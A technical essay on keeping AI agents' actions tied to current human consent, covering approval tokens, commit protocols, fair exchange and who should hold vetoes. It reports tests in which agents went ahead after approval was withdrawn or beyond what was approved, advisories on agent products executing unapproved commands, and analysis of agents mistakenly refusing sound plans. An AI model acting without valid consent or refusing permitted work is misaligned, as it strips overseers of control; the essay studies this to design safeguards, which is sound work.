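A single approval has to pass every part of the check. Suppose someone approves a change to a support ticket at version 7, and the system records this as approval 3. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it. Neither approval passes, because approval 3 is for the old version and approval 4 has been withdrawn.

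| | Is it still live? | Is it for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it is for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

A poorly written program might check separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval names version 8. Both checks pass, so the program makes the change, although nobody currently approves it at version 8. The program has checked only that each condition is met by some approval, when it should have checked that a single approval meets every condition.

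Santos-Grueiro prevents this by labelling each piece of evidence with the justification it belongs to and rejecting any set with mixed labels. When he removed that rule from a test system, the system accepted the mixed approval. He built that case himself, so it doesn't show how often such mixing happens in practice. A second approval can still help if it is complete. For example, if the finance director withdraws consent but another authorised manager has approved the same payment on the current terms, the bank can go ahead.

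### Carrying consent to another service

The check is harder when one service records approvals and another carries out the action. The bank could ask the company's approval service whether the director still agrees, but the director might withdraw between the answer and the payment. Asking again just before paying shortens this gap but doesn't eliminate it.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is to reserve the approval itself. The approval service issues a token that names the exact action and the version of the facts behind it, with an expiry time and a single-use number. The bank uses up the token in the same step as the payment. In tests with separate approval and ticket services, this was the only one of five methods that stopped the action when the approver withdrew after the first successful check.

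In those tests, the withdrawal always came before the approval service issued the reservation. Once the bank holds a reservation, a withdrawal no longer stops the payment. In one step-by-step test, a service issued a reservation at tick 10, valid until tick 12. The approver withdrew at tick 11, but the reservation still worked at tick 12. The service refused it at tick 13, and also refused a second use. If a reservation lasts *τ* and each service's clock is wrong by at most *ε*, the action can happen up to *τ* + 2*ε* after the reservation was issued. For a ten-minute reservation and clocks accurate to one second, that is ten minutes and two seconds.

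A shorter reservation lifetime makes withdrawals effective sooner but causes more good actions to fail. With sixteen workers making requests through one program, almost no action finished within a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, even when the workers were changing different things. About 99 per cent finished within one second. Much of the delay came from the test program, but an agent that must call a model between getting a reservation and using it would need far longer.

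*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that when a permission has only a time limit, the possible damage grows with the agent's speed. An agent making ten payments a second could make 600 during a one-minute permission, but only one with a single-use permission. Retries need the same protection. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) allows a replacement for a reservation only after the service has certified that the first attempt had no effect and can no longer have one.

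### How often approvals and actions come apart

Some products have already had these problems. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code, covering flaws that have all since been fixed. In twelve, the product did something the approval had never covered, although nothing had changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw showed the user a command but left out some of its arguments. In the other five, the product relied on an approval after a change that should have ended it, as when a user approved running a script and OpenClaw ran it after someone had rewritten it.

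Checking only whether the user had withdrawn consent would have caught none of the 12. The numbers don't show how common such failures are, because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw and the selection rules excluded many other kinds of bug.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice a change themselves. Five models worked on 18 tasks under instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approver withdrew consent or one of the conditions changed. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows in how many runs the agent completed the task without valid approval.

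| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused to process some of the tasks. The first column overstates the agents' carelessness, since in 22 of the 36 cases they could not have discovered the change. But when their ordinary tools could have revealed it, they still went ahead more than half the time.

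Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. Qwen often prepared and made the change in a single step, so a notice had no time to reach it. The status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but the other models did so in at most half. A company that wants its agents to respect a withdrawal should therefore notify them of it instead of relying on them to check.

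Ordinary measures of success don't reveal that an agent acted after approval was withdrawn. In three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro withdrew approval just before the agent's first change to the shop's database. Four of the five models made the change in all twelve of their runs, and the benchmark's official scorer gave every run full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

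In a longer test, agents built with OpenHands, an open-source tool for software development, had to fix a bug and then publish the result. After the agent had read its approval to publish, the owner withdrew it without telling the agent. When the publishing service didn't check approvals, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 published in all twelve of their runs. When it did check, no agent published to the live site in any of the twelve runs. In eleven of them, the agent instead published to a test site for which it had separate approval, as its instructions allowed, and in the other it stopped.

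Qwen and Gemma rarely reached the publishing step. For the stronger models, the service's rule guaranteed both results once the agents tried to publish, so the useful finding is that they tried. These agents had a command for checking the approval's status, but in the protected runs none used it before first trying to publish.

The check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. Much of the work is deciding which facts each approval depends on, because the service can't check a condition that nobody has listed.

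### When the reasoning is out of date

An agent may rely on information that no approval mentions. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) considers an agent that reads stock levels, a vendor's certificate, a spending policy and a manager's approval before placing an order. Any of these may change while the agent is thinking. The paper's strict rule accepts the order only if everything the agent read is still valid and unchanged at a single moment, and stays that way until the database has permanently recorded the result.

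The rule treats a document's content separately from its status. An issuer may revoke a certificate after the agent has read it, leaving the file unchanged. In the supplier plan, the third agent might have searched for reports of forced labour and found none. A report published at 10:10 changes the result of that search without changing any document the agent read. If the system recorded the search as one of the agent's inputs, the strict rule would stop the import declaration.

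He and Yu also offer a weaker rule for cases where a change may not matter. The proposed action must be acceptable under the current facts, taken together, but the agent's original reasoning need not still hold. Suppose the company may have at most 100,000 euros in deposits outstanding and currently has 40,000, so the new 40,000 deposit would bring the total to 80,000. The plan would still be acceptable if the existing deposits rose to 55,000, or if the limit fell to 85,000. If both happened, the total would be 95,000, which is over the new limit.

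In a simulation where outside information changed for 20 per cent of transactions, 80.1 per cent of all transactions went through under the strict rule and 92.8 per cent under the weaker one. He and Yu report that their system handled all 28 test scenarios correctly, but in one description they say that the weaker rule properly accepted an order of 60 with 45 already outstanding and a limit of 80. That can't be right, because the total is 105, and elsewhere they use the same numbers as an example of an order that the rule must reject.

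To keep an outside fact valid until the result is recorded, He and Yu allow four arrangements:

- The fact is in the same database as the action, and the database locks it.
- The organisation responsible for the fact promises to keep it unchanged until it learns the outcome.
- That organisation takes part in an atomic commit protocol.
- It guarantees the fact for a fixed period, and the company can prove that it will finish in time.

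Only proof of a commit or an abort releases a promise of the second kind, so a lost answer could leave the organisation waiting indefinitely, much like a prepared participant. Santos-Grueiro's reservations expire on their own, but one may run out before the action happens, so the choice is again between blocking and risking a half-finished plan.

Many outside services would offer neither. A news site, for example, won't freeze its search results while a company pays a deposit. He and Yu also prove a limit that applies whatever the services offer. If two situations look identical to the checking program but the action is valid in only one, a program that ever acts in the valid situation will also act in the invalid one, so it can avoid mistakes only by refusing in both. So if conditions at the factory get worse and nobody records it, no last-minute check will help.

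### Why a late veto conflicts with all-or-nothing

Suppose each agent has current information and may refuse at any time before it acts. The second agent pays the deposit at 10:20, and the first cancels the old contract at 10:40. Neither action can be undone.

1. If the plan can ever succeed, there is a run in which the payment takes effect at 10:20 and the cancellation at 10:40.
2. In that run, the first agent could still have refused at 10:30.
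3. Now take a run that is identical until 10:30, when the first agent does refuse. The bank has already paid, because nothing was different at 10:20.
4. The cancellation never happens and nobody can reverse the payment, so the plan ends half done.

This argument assumes that the network delivers every message instantly, the clocks agree and both agents follow the rules, unlike the impossibility results about lost messages and crashes. Making the system more reliable therefore can't remove the conflict. To guarantee an all-or-nothing outcome, the company has to either end the first agent's veto before the payment or make both actions take effect at a single shared point.

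In classical commit protocols, including Gray and Lamport's, a participant can no longer refuse once it has voted yes. By the argument above, this limit can come somewhat later, since a refusal does no damage if it arrives before the first irreversible action. Payment systems have a similar limit. Switzerland's *Financial Market Infrastructure Ordinance* (2015) requires them to specify when a payment order becomes irrevocable.

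A refusal has to reach the coordinator before it decides whether to commit. The same log should record refusals and the commit decision, so that their order is clear. *Beyond Memory* makes this point about logging withdrawn permissions. If a separate remote service records withdrawals, the company can know only that its information is no older than some limit. If a refusal can take two minutes to arrive and the coordinator decides at 10:20, the agents should be told that their deadline is 10:18.

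### Ways around the conflict

The argument applies only when an irreversible action happens before another agent's last chance to refuse. If the plan contains only one irreversible action, the company can put it last and compensate for the other actions after a late refusal. If there are two, one has to go first unless both happen at a single point. The later action can also be reversible. If the payment has been made and the third agent then refuses to file its declaration, the plan is half done, even though the company could have withdrawn the declaration once it was filed.

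If only one agent needs a late veto, it can act first, and everyone else's veto can end before it acts. When several irreversible actions happen at different times, at most one participant can keep its veto until its own turn, and that participant must act first. This may conflict with the safest order. If the agent cancelling the old contract needed the late veto, the company would have to cancel before paying. With the failure rates assumed earlier, that would raise the expected loss from 388 to 5,940 euros per plan.

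Sending two requests at the same time doesn't create a single point at which both take effect, but the old supplier might agree that its contract ends automatically when the bank records the deposit. One entry at the bank would then both complete the deposit and end the contract, and either agent could refuse until the bank made that entry. This would completely solve the problem for these two actions, if the old supplier were willing to let its contract depend on another company's payment.

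A simple program could also finish the plan by sending the stored cancellation, but the first agent would then lose its veto when it handed the cancellation over.

Finally, the company could keep the late veto and shorten the gap between the two actions, since a veto does no harm in runs where nobody uses it. Suppose the first agent finds a reason to object once in every 1,000 hours, on average. With 20 minutes between the actions, about one plan in 3,000 would end half done. With one second, about one in 3.6 million would, a risk many companies would accept. However, these estimates are too low if the payment itself can reveal the problem, for instance if the bank's confirmation shows that the money went to a different firm.

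### Perfect checks and half-finished plans

Commit-time authorization checks that each action has valid consent when it is carried out, but it can still leave a set of actions half done. Suppose the finance director has approved both the payment and the cancellation. The bank checks for consent at 10:20 and pays. The director withdraws both approvals at 10:30, so the company's mail server, which checks at 10:40, refuses to send the cancellation. Both services acted correctly, but the company has paid the new supplier and is still bound to the old one.

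Without the second check, the cancellation would have gone out against the director's wishes and completed the plan. Checking each action separately therefore prevents some unauthorised actions but leaves those plans half-finished. That may be better, but it isn't all-or-nothing. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee explicitly doesn't cover completing a task or recovering from a partly completed one.

*Matoi* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that posted pairs of comments on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and checked permission before each comment. In one scenario, Wang withdrew permission after the first comment. In both runs, the first comment stayed and the system refused to post the second, as the rules required. Wang says the system doesn't make the pair all-or-nothing.

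Carrying out one part of a plan can invalidate the approval for another part. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests with LangChain, a framework for building agents, each of the five models requested two changes to a ticket at once, and a reviewer approved both at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to the next version, so the approval for the second was out of date. In all five runs, the unprotected system made the second change anyway, and the protected one refused it. Three of the models then got fresh approval and finished, but Sonnet and Qwen left the second change undone, although nobody had objected to it.

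The company can avoid this by treating consent to the plan as a single matter. The table compares three ways of checking the director's approval, assuming nothing else goes wrong.

| When the company checks | Withdrawn before the payment | Withdrawn between the payment and the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Before each action | Neither action happens | Only the payment happens |
| Once, before the payment | Neither action happens | Both happen, the cancellation without current consent |
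| Before the payment, after reserving consent to both | Neither action happens | Both happen, under the reserved consent |

Cordon, a system by Chen and colleagues, holds every outgoing action while it checks once that the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy all support the whole task. After it releases the actions, it can only record what happens or compensate for it.

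Reserving consent leads to the same actions as a single check, but the director agrees in advance that a withdrawal after the payment won't count. The services can also verify the reservation when the cancellation goes out, instead of skipping the check. The coordinator must obtain every reservation before it allows the first action, and each one must last until the final action is complete, including any retries. If a slow network delays the cancellation until after its reservation expires at 10:35, the company again ends up with only the payment. A reservation that never expires could leave the director unable to withdraw for days during an outage.

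## Participants who refuse for their own advantage

The three agents in the supplier plan work for the same company, so none of them gains by leaving the plan half done, but the new supplier might. Suppose the supplier's agent holds a code that releases a first shipment from a warehouse, and the company's 40,000 euros is the price of that shipment. If the second agent pays first, the supplier's agent can keep the money and decline to send the code. If the supplier's agent sends the code first, the company can collect the goods and decline to pay.

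Two-phase commit doesn't stop an agent from refusing for its own advantage. Even after both agents vote yes and the coordinator records a commit, whichever agent acts last still gains by breaking its promise. It can also pass off its refusal as a crash or a moral objection, so the coordinator can't rely on the reason it gives.

### Why two parties need a third

Researchers call this problem fair exchange. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, assume that each party starts with an item and a description of what it wants in return. A protocol must then meet three requirements:

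1. **Effectiveness.** If both parties follow the protocol, neither wants to abandon the exchange and both items match their descriptions, each party gets the other's item.
2. **Termination.** A party that follows the protocol eventually reaches either success or abort.
3. **Fairness.** If a party breaks the rules or an item doesn't match its description, no honest party wins or loses anything valuable.

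Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that two parties can't achieve this by themselves. In Pagnia and colleagues' version of the proof, the protocol runs in rounds, with one message in each direction per round. Suppose the company first has enough information to use the code after round ten. The supplier's agent has no reason to take part in round ten unless it already has the money. So it must have the money by the end of round nine, and it could stop then, leaving the company with neither the money nor the code.

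In 1999, Pagnia and Gärtner reached the same conclusion by relating fair exchange to consensus and adapting the theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson. That theorem assumes that messages can be delayed indefinitely, but Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even when messages arrive on time, fair exchange is impossible without an identified process that everyone trusts beforehand.

### What the third party supplies

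The simplest solution is escrow, in which both agents send their items to a trusted third party. The third party checks each item against its description, then forwards both if they pass or returns both if either fails. This removes the advantage of acting last because neither agent can receive anything until both have handed over their items.

The third party must be honest and available. Pagnia and colleagues conjecture that it must, at a minimum, eventually answer every request and have storage that survives a crash. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) calls this arrangement foolproof but extremely costly, because every exchange must go through the third party.

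Asokan, Schunter and Waidner proposed optimistic fair exchange, in which the third party acts only in disputes. For the shipment, it could work like this:

1. The supplier's agent encrypts the code so that the third party can open it, signs the result and sends it to the second agent.
2. The second agent checks the signature and pays.
3. The supplier's agent sends the code itself. If it does, the third party never has to get involved.
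4. If it doesn't, the second agent sends the encrypted code and proof of payment to the third party, which opens the code and passes it on.

The supplier's agent might have encrypted something other than the code. The third party would discover this when it decrypted the item and could prove who had cheated, but the company would still need a way to recover its money. If the item is a digital signature, a cryptographic proof can show in advance that the right one was encrypted. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a protocol for exchanging signatures in which either party can also force the exchange to end promptly and fairly without the other's cooperation.

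If one party asks the third party to cancel the exchange and the other asks it to complete the exchange, the third party has to grant the request it receives first and reject the other. Its record of that decision then serves the same purpose as the coordinator's commit record.

In *Reducing Fair Exchange to Atomic Commit* (2004), Avoine, Gärtner and colleagues replace the separate third party with a tamper-proof module in each participant's machine. The modules exchange the items secretly, check them and hold an atomic commit vote. They release the items to the participants only after a commit. Ordinary consensus wouldn't work because it doesn't let a single module veto the exchange.

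An owner can't alter its module but can cut the module's connection, so messages can still be lost. The module that starts the exchange therefore chooses a secret number of rounds, much as in Varghese and Lynch's protocol for the two generals, and the exchange commits only after every round succeeds. An owner who cuts the connection gains an unfair advantage only if the cut falls in the last round.

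### A swap with two deadlines

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, so no single owner can rewrite it. *Fair exchange in the blockchain* (Roscoe, Chen and Lei, 2018) describes it as a sort of trusted third party made up of many untrusted ones. Exchanges that use blockchains therefore don't contradict the impossibility result.

Suppose the company holds digital money on one blockchain and the warehouse records who owns the shipment on another. The two agents can exchange the money for ownership of the shipment using a hashed timelock. Each agent locks its asset in a small program on the blockchain, called a contract. The contract hands the asset over if it receives a certain secret before a deadline and otherwise returns it. It stores only a hash of the secret, a fingerprint that lets anyone check the secret without being able to work it out.

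Suppose the swap starts at 12:00, and one hour is always enough for one agent to act and the other to notice.

1. By 13:00, the second agent chooses a secret and locks the 40,000 euros. The supplier can collect them with the secret until 16:00.
2. By 14:00, the supplier's agent locks the title using the same hash. The company can collect it with the secret until 15:00.
3. Before 15:00, the second agent sends the secret to the title contract and receives the title. The secret is now public.
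4. Before 16:00, the supplier's agent copies the secret to the money contract and collects the 40,000 euros.

| Who stops, and when | What the company ends up with | What the supplier ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| The second agent, before locking the money | The money | The title |
| The supplier's agent, before locking the title | The money, returned at 16:00 | The title |
| The second agent, before revealing the secret | The money, returned at 16:00 | The title, returned at 15:00 |
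| The supplier's agent, before collecting the money | The title, and the money at 16:00 | Neither |
| Nobody | The title | The money |

The fourth row shows a half-finished exchange in which only the party that stopped loses anything. This depends on the order in which the agents lock their assets and on the deadlines. If the supplier's agent locked the title first, the second agent could use the secret to take it without locking any money. If both deadlines were 15:00, the second agent could reveal the secret at 14:59 and leave the supplier's agent too little time to collect the money.

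*Failure is (literally) an Option* (Engel, Herlihy and Xue, 2021) presents this kind of swap as a hardened version of two-phase commit. Locking an asset corresponds to preparing and voting yes. But a database participant that crashes after voting can restart and learn the outcome, whereas a supplier whose agent is offline from 15:00 to 16:00 loses both the goods and the payment. The supplier should therefore have a simple program collect the money.

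### A free option on the price

Once both agents have locked their assets, the second agent can wait until nearly 15:00 before it decides. Suppose the shipment is worth 40,000 euros at 14:00 and is equally likely to be worth 42,000 or 38,000 by 15:00. The company completes the swap if the price has risen and otherwise lets it expire. The supplier then ends up with either 40,000 euros or goods worth 38,000, an average of 39,000. In a binding exchange, it would always have received 40,000.

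The company has in effect received a free option worth 1,000 euros. *Atomic Swaptions* (2018) makes the same observation about swaps in general. The company would have the same option if it cast an ordinary yes vote that it could withdraw until 15:00. Longer deadlines protect against outages but also make the option more valuable. If prices move at random, an option that lasts four times as long is worth roughly twice as much.

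The supplier also gets an option, because its agent can watch the price between 13:00 and 14:00 before deciding whether to lock the title, while the company's money stays locked until 16:00. When a party abandons a swap this way after the market has moved, Engel and colleagues call it a sore loser attack. Someone could also start swaps they don't intend to finish, just to keep a competitor's money locked up.

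*Transferable Cross-Chain Options* (2022) describes several remedies. The party with the option can pay for it in advance, or pay a premium if it walks away. The parties can also split the exchange into many small swaps, which limits what either can gain from each one. This works only if the goods are divisible.

Premiums create a similar problem, because someone has to lock a premium first. Engel and colleagues solve this by starting with small amounts, which a party can better afford to lock up. In their version, the second agent deposits its premium first, then the supplier's agent deposits its own, and they lock the money and the title only after that.

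Suppose each agent should receive 800 euros if the other walks away. That is 2 per cent of the price, a rate Engel and colleagues think is often appropriate. The second agent then has to deposit 1,600 euros. If it never reveals the secret, the supplier's agent receives that deposit but can't collect the payment, so it forfeits its own 800-euro premium and is left with 800 euros. The two extra steps can also keep the money locked until 18:00 instead of 16:00.

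A premium of 800 euros wouldn't stop the company from walking away in this example, because it would still save 2,000 euros by doing so. To compensate the supplier fully on average, the company would have to pay 2,000 euros whenever it walked away, or 1,000 in advance. The contract would also charge the same premium if the second agent crashed or stopped because it had found evidence of forced labour.

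### Swaps among many parties

*Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (Herlihy, 2018) extends hashed timelocks to any number of parties. In its example, Carol wants to sell her Cadillac for bitcoins. Alice wants the car but has a different digital currency, and Bob is willing to trade bitcoins for that currency.

With one-hour steps, Alice creates a secret and locks her coins for Bob with a deadline six hours after the start. Bob then locks his bitcoins for Carol with a five-hour deadline, and Carol locks the car's title for Alice with a four-hour deadline. Alice uses the secret to take the title, which reveals the secret to Carol. Carol then uses it to take the bitcoins, which reveals it to Bob. Because the deadlines are an hour apart, Bob and Carol each have an hour to collect after someone takes their asset. If Carol stops without collecting, Alice has the car, Bob gets his bitcoins back and only Carol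 loses.

In the general case, each transfer can be represented by an arrow from the giver to the receiver. Herlihy calls a protocol atomic if every transfer happens when everyone follows the rules, nobody who follows the rules gives something up without receiving everything they expected, and no group can gain by breaking the rules. He proves that such a protocol exists exactly when you can get from any party to any other by following the arrows.

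The condition is necessary because of free riders. If one group gives something to a second group and the arrows never lead back, the first group can complete its own transfers and leave out the second. In the supplier plan, the old supplier would have no reason to take part if it had to release the company from its contract and received nothing, so the company might have to pay it a fee.

Larger swaps may need several parties to create secrets, whom Herlihy calls leaders. Everyone else locks an asset only after everyone who owes them something has locked it. Every loop of arrows must contain a leader, because otherwise each party in the loop would wait for the one before it, causing a deadlock. When everyone follows the rules, the swap finishes within 2*d*Δ, where Δ is the length of a step and *d* is the longest route along the arrows. In the Cadillac example, *d* is three, so the swap finishes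 within six hours.

Fixed deadlines fail when a swap has more than one leader, so Herlihy bases each deadline on the route the secret has taken and requires each party along that route to add a signature. *On HTLC-Based Protocols for Multi-Party Cross-Chain Swaps* (2024) shows that plain hashed timelocks are enough only for a restricted class of swaps.

### When "no worse off" replaces all-or-nothing

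In a swap, each party must also own at the start whatever it will give away, which rules out brokers. *Cross-chain Deals and Adversarial Commerce* (Herlihy, Liskov and Shrira, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who starts with neither tickets nor coins, buys theatre tickets from Bob for 100 coins and sells them to Carol for 101.

In their solution, Bob puts the tickets in escrow and Carol puts in her coins. The contracts then record provisional transfers of the tickets from Bob to Alice and from Alice to Carol, while the tickets remain in escrow. Each party checks the result and votes, and only Carol can judge whether these are the seats she wants.

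Herlihy and colleagues argue that no protocol can force an all-or-nothing outcome on parties who may break the rules. In another of their examples, Alice brokers an exchange of two currencies between Bob and Carol, using her own coins to save time. A virus then stops her from communicating with Bob. Bob's deadline passes and he takes his coins back, but Carol's side of the deal goes through, so Alice has to pay Carol without being paid by Bob.

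They therefore replace all-or-nothing with three conditions. Every party that follows the rules must end up with a result it finds acceptable, and none of its assets may stay in escrow forever. If everyone follows the rules and wants the deal, all the transfers must happen. A party always accepts a completed deal, no deal, or any result better for it than either of those. It may also decide in advance to accept some partial results.

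For a company that cares only about its own side of a deal, this may be enough, because it gets either what it was promised or its assets back. The conditions also prevent the unlimited waiting of two-phase commit. But the change has several drawbacks:

- The parties no longer share one outcome. Bob's deal can fail while Carol's succeeds, which is a problem if they need both results for a common purpose.
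- A party that goes offline counts as having broken the rules. If an attacker cuts off Alice and Carol at the wrong moment, Bob can end up with both the coins and the tickets. Longer deadlines make such an attack more expensive.
- A party whose money is returned after six hours counts as no worse off, even if the price has moved against it. The free option is therefore compatible with all three conditions.

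A second protocol avoids the split between Bob and Carol by recording every vote on one shared ledger. The deal commits if everyone votes yes before anyone votes to abort. A party that has voted yes can switch to abort until the last yes arrives, but must first give the others a reasonable time to vote. This protects early voters if the last one delays to watch the price. Herlihy and colleagues sketch a proof, adapted from Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, that some shared ledger of this kind is necessary if there may be a period when message delays have no limit.

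### Deliveries, messages and physical acts

These protocols control entries on ledgers. Herlihy notes that his theorem would fail if Carol learned Alice's secret and then had a drone deliver the Cadillac to Alice's driveway without recording the transfer. He therefore assumes that blockchains record every transfer of value.

A more practical test, from Pagnia and colleagues, is whether a third party could supply a missing item or take back one already delivered. This test gives mixed results for the supplier plan.

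| Part of the plan | Could a third party supply it? | Could a third party take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| The payment | Yes, from money in escrow | Only if the payment system allows it, often for a limited time |
| The release code | Yes, from a copy deposited in advance | Only if the warehouse cancels the code before anyone uses it |
| The cancellation letter | Yes, from a signed copy | No, unless the old supplier agrees |
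| Transporting the goods | No, but it could pay another haulier | No |

These methods can therefore work for messages too. A third party can hold a signed copy of the cancellation letter and send it when the other conditions are met, though it can't unsend the letter afterward. It is harder to prove when a message arrived, because only the recipient knows. The old supplier could claim that the letter came after midnight, so the company should get the supplier to agree in advance to treat the third party's receipt as proof of delivery.

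Physical acts are harder still, because if a haulier takes the money and doesn't drive, the third party can only return the money or pay someone else. Pagnia and colleagues rank compensation below getting the promised item on their scale of fairness, and they rank compensation that requires an outside dispute just above no fairness. Even so, ordinary commerce often relies on compensation.

A blockchain can show who owns the shipment, but someone still has to check that the crates contain the right goods. *Public Channel-Based Fair Exchange Protocols with Advertising* (Della Monica, Visconti and colleagues, 2025) points out that a seller can show physical goods to a buyer before the sale without giving them away, whereas a buyer who has seen a digital file can copy it. The seller of a digital file can instead provide an encrypted copy and a cryptographic proof that it matches a preview. In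 earlier systems the paper describes, the buyer locks the payment in a contract, and the seller has to reveal the decryption key to collect it.

### Agent commerce in 2026

Many current systems for trade between agents add an evaluator to the escrow. One agent locks its payment and another does the work. The evaluator, which may also be an AI agent, decides whether the work meets the agreed requirements. If the evaluator approves, the escrow pays. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an escrow can work perfectly and still pay for bad work, because it checks only that the evaluator approved.

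Of the 12 systems and standards examined, none fully limited the risk of accepting bad work. Seven limited it partly or under extra assumptions, and five, including the payment protocols AP2, x402 and MPP, didn't limit it at all. Those three protocols show that someone authorised a payment, but not that the work was satisfactory. In the supplier plan, they could confirm that the company had approved the 40,000 euros, but not what was in the crates.

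An evaluator can also refuse to decide. Sun and colleagues found that two of the systems, Virtuals' ACP and the draft standard ERC-8183, had no established way for work to be accepted within a fixed time without the evaluator's decision. A provider that had done good work could therefore remain unpaid.

A deadline would end the wait, but someone has to choose what happens when it passes. Refunding the buyer would give a dishonest buyer a reason to get the evaluator to stall, and paying the seller would give a dishonest seller the same reason. Passing the case to a second evaluator avoids both incentives, but evaluators that use the same model may make the same mistake.

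An agent may also accept an offer without making a real commitment. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) considers an airline whose agent has to book rooms in three competing hotels after a flight disruption. They argue that an acceptance is a real commitment only if the agent had the authority to accept those exact terms and the hotel has reserved the rooms. Existing protocols can carry the messages and authorisations, but the companies' own software has to connect them. This was a design study with simulated checks, so it doesn't show how often real bookings fail for this reason.

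Each hotel may see only its own negotiations, so only the airline can tell whether the three bookings together cover all the passengers. If the hotels hold rooms for free, the airline's agent could take advantage of this by reserving more rooms than it needs at all three, waiting for a better price and releasing the rest, while the hotels turn away other guests. A hotel can limit this by charging for the hold or letting it expire quickly.

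## Who should hold a veto, and until when

A company has reason to grant vetoes sparingly, because some participants refuse for their own advantage and honest agents make mistakes. But if it grants too few, it may leave everyone who knows about the forced labour without the power to stop the supplier plan.

### Five possible veto holders

| Holder | What it knows | When it can last stop the plan safely | If it objects by mistake | If it falls silent |
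|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Its own part and whatever it has read | Before it votes yes | The company loses an attempt | The coordinator aborts at the deadline |
| Coordinator | All the votes and deadlines | Before it records the commit | The company loses an attempt | Agents that have voted yes wait |
| Outside service | Its own rules and the latest state of its records | Before any other irreversible action | A late objection leaves the plan half done | Nobody knows whether its part took effect |
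| Human supervisor | The company's aims, and facts the agents haven't seen | Before the coordinator records the commit | The company loses an attempt | The coordinator should abort |
| People affected | The harm to themselves | Before the commit, if they hear of the plan | The company loses an attempt | Nobody learns anything, since most never heard of the plan |

Participants have the strongest practical claim to a veto, because the plan needs them to act. The coordinator is usually a simple program that can't judge issues such as forced labour, so it should abort only to enforce a deadline or someone else's refusal.

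The bank and the customs office can refuse an action regardless of the company's protocol. They may also detect a problem later in the process than anyone else, such as an account that was frozen a second ago. The company can't take this power away, but it can ask for an earlier answer by requesting a hold, or schedule the bank's or customs office's action before the others.

A human supervisor may know something that isn't in the agents' records, such as what a lawyer said in a call. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, from 2023, when agents could do far less, described human approval as a standard safeguard for decisions such as a large irreversible payment. It also warned that people who must approve many actions quickly can't consider each one properly, and suggested minimum review times to keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp". In the supplier plan, the coordinator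 could ask the supervisor to approve the whole plan once, after the agents have voted, so that the supervisor sees all the evidence together.

The people an action affects may know the most about its harm and have the least chance to stop it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine three agents who could each start a project. Two favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. Bostrom and his co-authors see a moral argument for letting everyone affected vote, but leave the question open.

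Giving each affected person a veto would go much further than giving them a vote. If 1,000 people each mistakenly objected to one plan in 1,000, about 63 per cent of sound plans would be blocked. Some people would also object for their own advantage, as the old supplier might. It seems more workable to let affected people submit evidence before the vote, and to require a participant or the supervisor to answer it.

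### Twenty agents and one mistaken refusal

Suppose a plan needs the agreement of 20 agents, and each wrongly refuses 2 per cent of sound plans. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 agree to a sound plan is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. About a third of sound plans are therefore stopped, even though each agent judges 98 per cent of them correctly. With three agents, 94 per cent would go ahead. For 95 per cent to go ahead with 20 agents, each could wrongly refuse only about one sound plan in 390.

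Bostrom and colleagues call a closely related problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one member of a group can start something that affects everyone. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one landowner who thought they would do little harm. The more people who can act, the more likely that one of them badly overestimates the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the problem is formally the same, with the sign reversed, when any one member can spoil a plan.

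In their model, each agent estimates the plan's true value *V* with a random error. If *V* is positive and *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one agent wrongly refuses with probability *p* = *F*(−*V*). At least one of *N* independent agents refuses with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and *V* is also 1, each agent wrongly refuses about 16 per cent of the time. A group of three then stops the plan 40 per cent of the time, and a group of 20 stops it 97 per cent. The plan stops because the most pessimistic agent decides for everyone, even though no agent in the model is selfish or biased.

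An agent can correct for this bias towards refusing by asking what it should believe if it were the only one against the plan. In one of their examples, the values of plans vary as much as the agents' errors do. Applied to vetoes, this example implies that each of two agents should refuse only if its estimate of the plan's value is more than 0.54 standard deviations below zero, and each of four only if its estimate is a full standard deviation below. The group can instead take a majority vote, which came close to the best possible result in their five-agent example. Letting one arbitrarily chosen member decide, such as the tallest, also removes the bias, but the decision then depends on that member's errors alone.

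These remedies work best when all the agents judge the same facts. In the supplier plan, the third agent, which files the import declaration, may be the only one that has read about the factories. The next table compares three rules for 20 agents that each refuse 2 per cent of sound plans. It assumes that an agent that can see a problem refuses 59 per cent of the time, the average rate at which models correctly stopped in tests by Liu and colleagues.

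| Refusals needed to stop the plan | Sound plans that go ahead | Bad plans stopped if all 20 agents can see the problem | Bad plans stopped if only one can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | Almost all | 72% |
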